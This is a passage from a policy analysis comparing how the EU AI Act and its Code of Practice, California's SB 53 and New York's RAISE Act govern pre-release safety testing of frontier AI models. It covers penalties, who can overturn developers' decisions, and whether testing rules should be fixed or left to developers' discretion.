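The case for the exemption looks strongest when the developer never releases the model. It looks weaker when the model later goes on sale, because the Act requires the evaluation to happen before the sale. The wording favours the companies, though their reading would let the Commission punish a company for testing too little while giving it no power over a test that damaged somebody else's computers. That would be odd, but courts often have to apply definitions that produce odd results. If the companies are right, a developer could also keep its most capable model for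 internal use, and EU law would not require it to evaluate that model at all.

### California and New York make developers keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training a model in stages.

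Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results before deciding on release. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. In this respect SB 53 covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, although Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties still begin at release.

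California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish these documents, makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The attorney general cannot order another test or reject a framework for requiring too little testing. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, so evidence that a developer broke its framework would often have to come from an employee. The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations.

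A law that holds companies to their own commitments can discourage exact ones. A company that commits to eight weeks of outside testing breaks the law if it stops after six, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a commitment to "appropriate" testing. Developers can also rewrite a commitment shortly before it binds them, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change like this to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company does not need anyone's permission.

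The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could therefore have acted against a company with an inadequate safety plan, even if the company had followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

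| | Who makes the first choice | Who can overturn it | On what evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 | The agency proposing the regulation | The budget office's reviewers, and later the courts | The agency's analysis | Before the regulation is final, or in a later lawsuit |
| EU Code and AI Act | The developer | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | The developer's report, its answers to questions, and the Commission's own tests | From the day of release, and probably months later |
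| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody, but the attorney general can sue over a broken or misleading promise | Published documents, incident reports and employees' disclosures | After a violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody, but the attorney general can sue as in California | Much the same, plus what the new office collects | After a violation, from January 2027 |

The penalties also differ greatly. Suppose a company with $40 billion in revenue thinks that skipping a $500,000 outside evaluation carries a 5% chance of the maximum fine. In the EU its expected loss would be $60 million, so it should pay for the evaluation. In California its expected loss from a single violation would be $50,000, so the fine alone would not change its decision, though bad publicity might matter more and fines for several violations would add up. But a large fine deters only if the regulator can prove a breach.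 It is easier to prove that a company broke a promise than that it failed to meet the state of the art.

### Fixed requirements or discretion

A developer that bears only part of the harm will tend to buy too little testing, as in the invented example of the expert panel. Fixed requirements address this problem, which better evidence cannot solve. Common requirements also let outsiders compare companies. When each developer defines its own thresholds and picks its own tests, a reader can learn that two companies followed their plans but not which model is more dangerous. Voluntary disclosure had left large gaps before the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* noted that several companies had not published a safety framework and that many model reports left out safety evaluations.

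The argument for discretion is strongest where a rule would prescribe the method. Tests of AI models go out of date within a year or two, and a developer that had to keep running an obsolete one would waste staff time that could go into a better test. The industry was self-interested but correct in objecting to the draft commitment that would have required a share of engineering hours. Such a requirement is even worse than a prescribed test, because a company that found a way to do the same testing with half the staff would have to find unnecessary work for the other half.

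Routine paperwork can also waste effort, but a rule can limit the waste. The lobbying paper warned that reviewing the safety framework every six months would take researchers away from safety work. The final Code requires developers to review the framework at least once a year. They must update the report on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model is coming out within a month.

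A month of testing with outside experts is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. The Code therefore lets smaller companies report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help, while California exempts them from most of its requirements. But the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not its developer's revenue, and a small company could build on someone else's powerful model. Public funding for outside evaluation would spare start-ups the expense while still getting their models tested.

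A rule avoids much of this conflict if it fixes the conditions of testing and lets evaluators choose the tests. Four weeks of access, a version of the model without safeguards, and the right to publish would be as useful for a test invented next year as for one that exists now. The Code already sets some of these conditions. For models on the market, developers that sign must give independent researchers adequate free access, and normally cannot delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

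The EU could also require developers who claim the "similarly safe" exception to send the AI Office their justification 20 business days before release, so that the office could object while an outside evaluation was still possible. This would delay a few releases, but developers need the benchmark scores for their claims anyway. Finding people to check the claims would be harder, and without them an earlier deadline would do little good. In 2025 the chairs who drafted the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' own declarations, on which the Act's most demanding duties rest.
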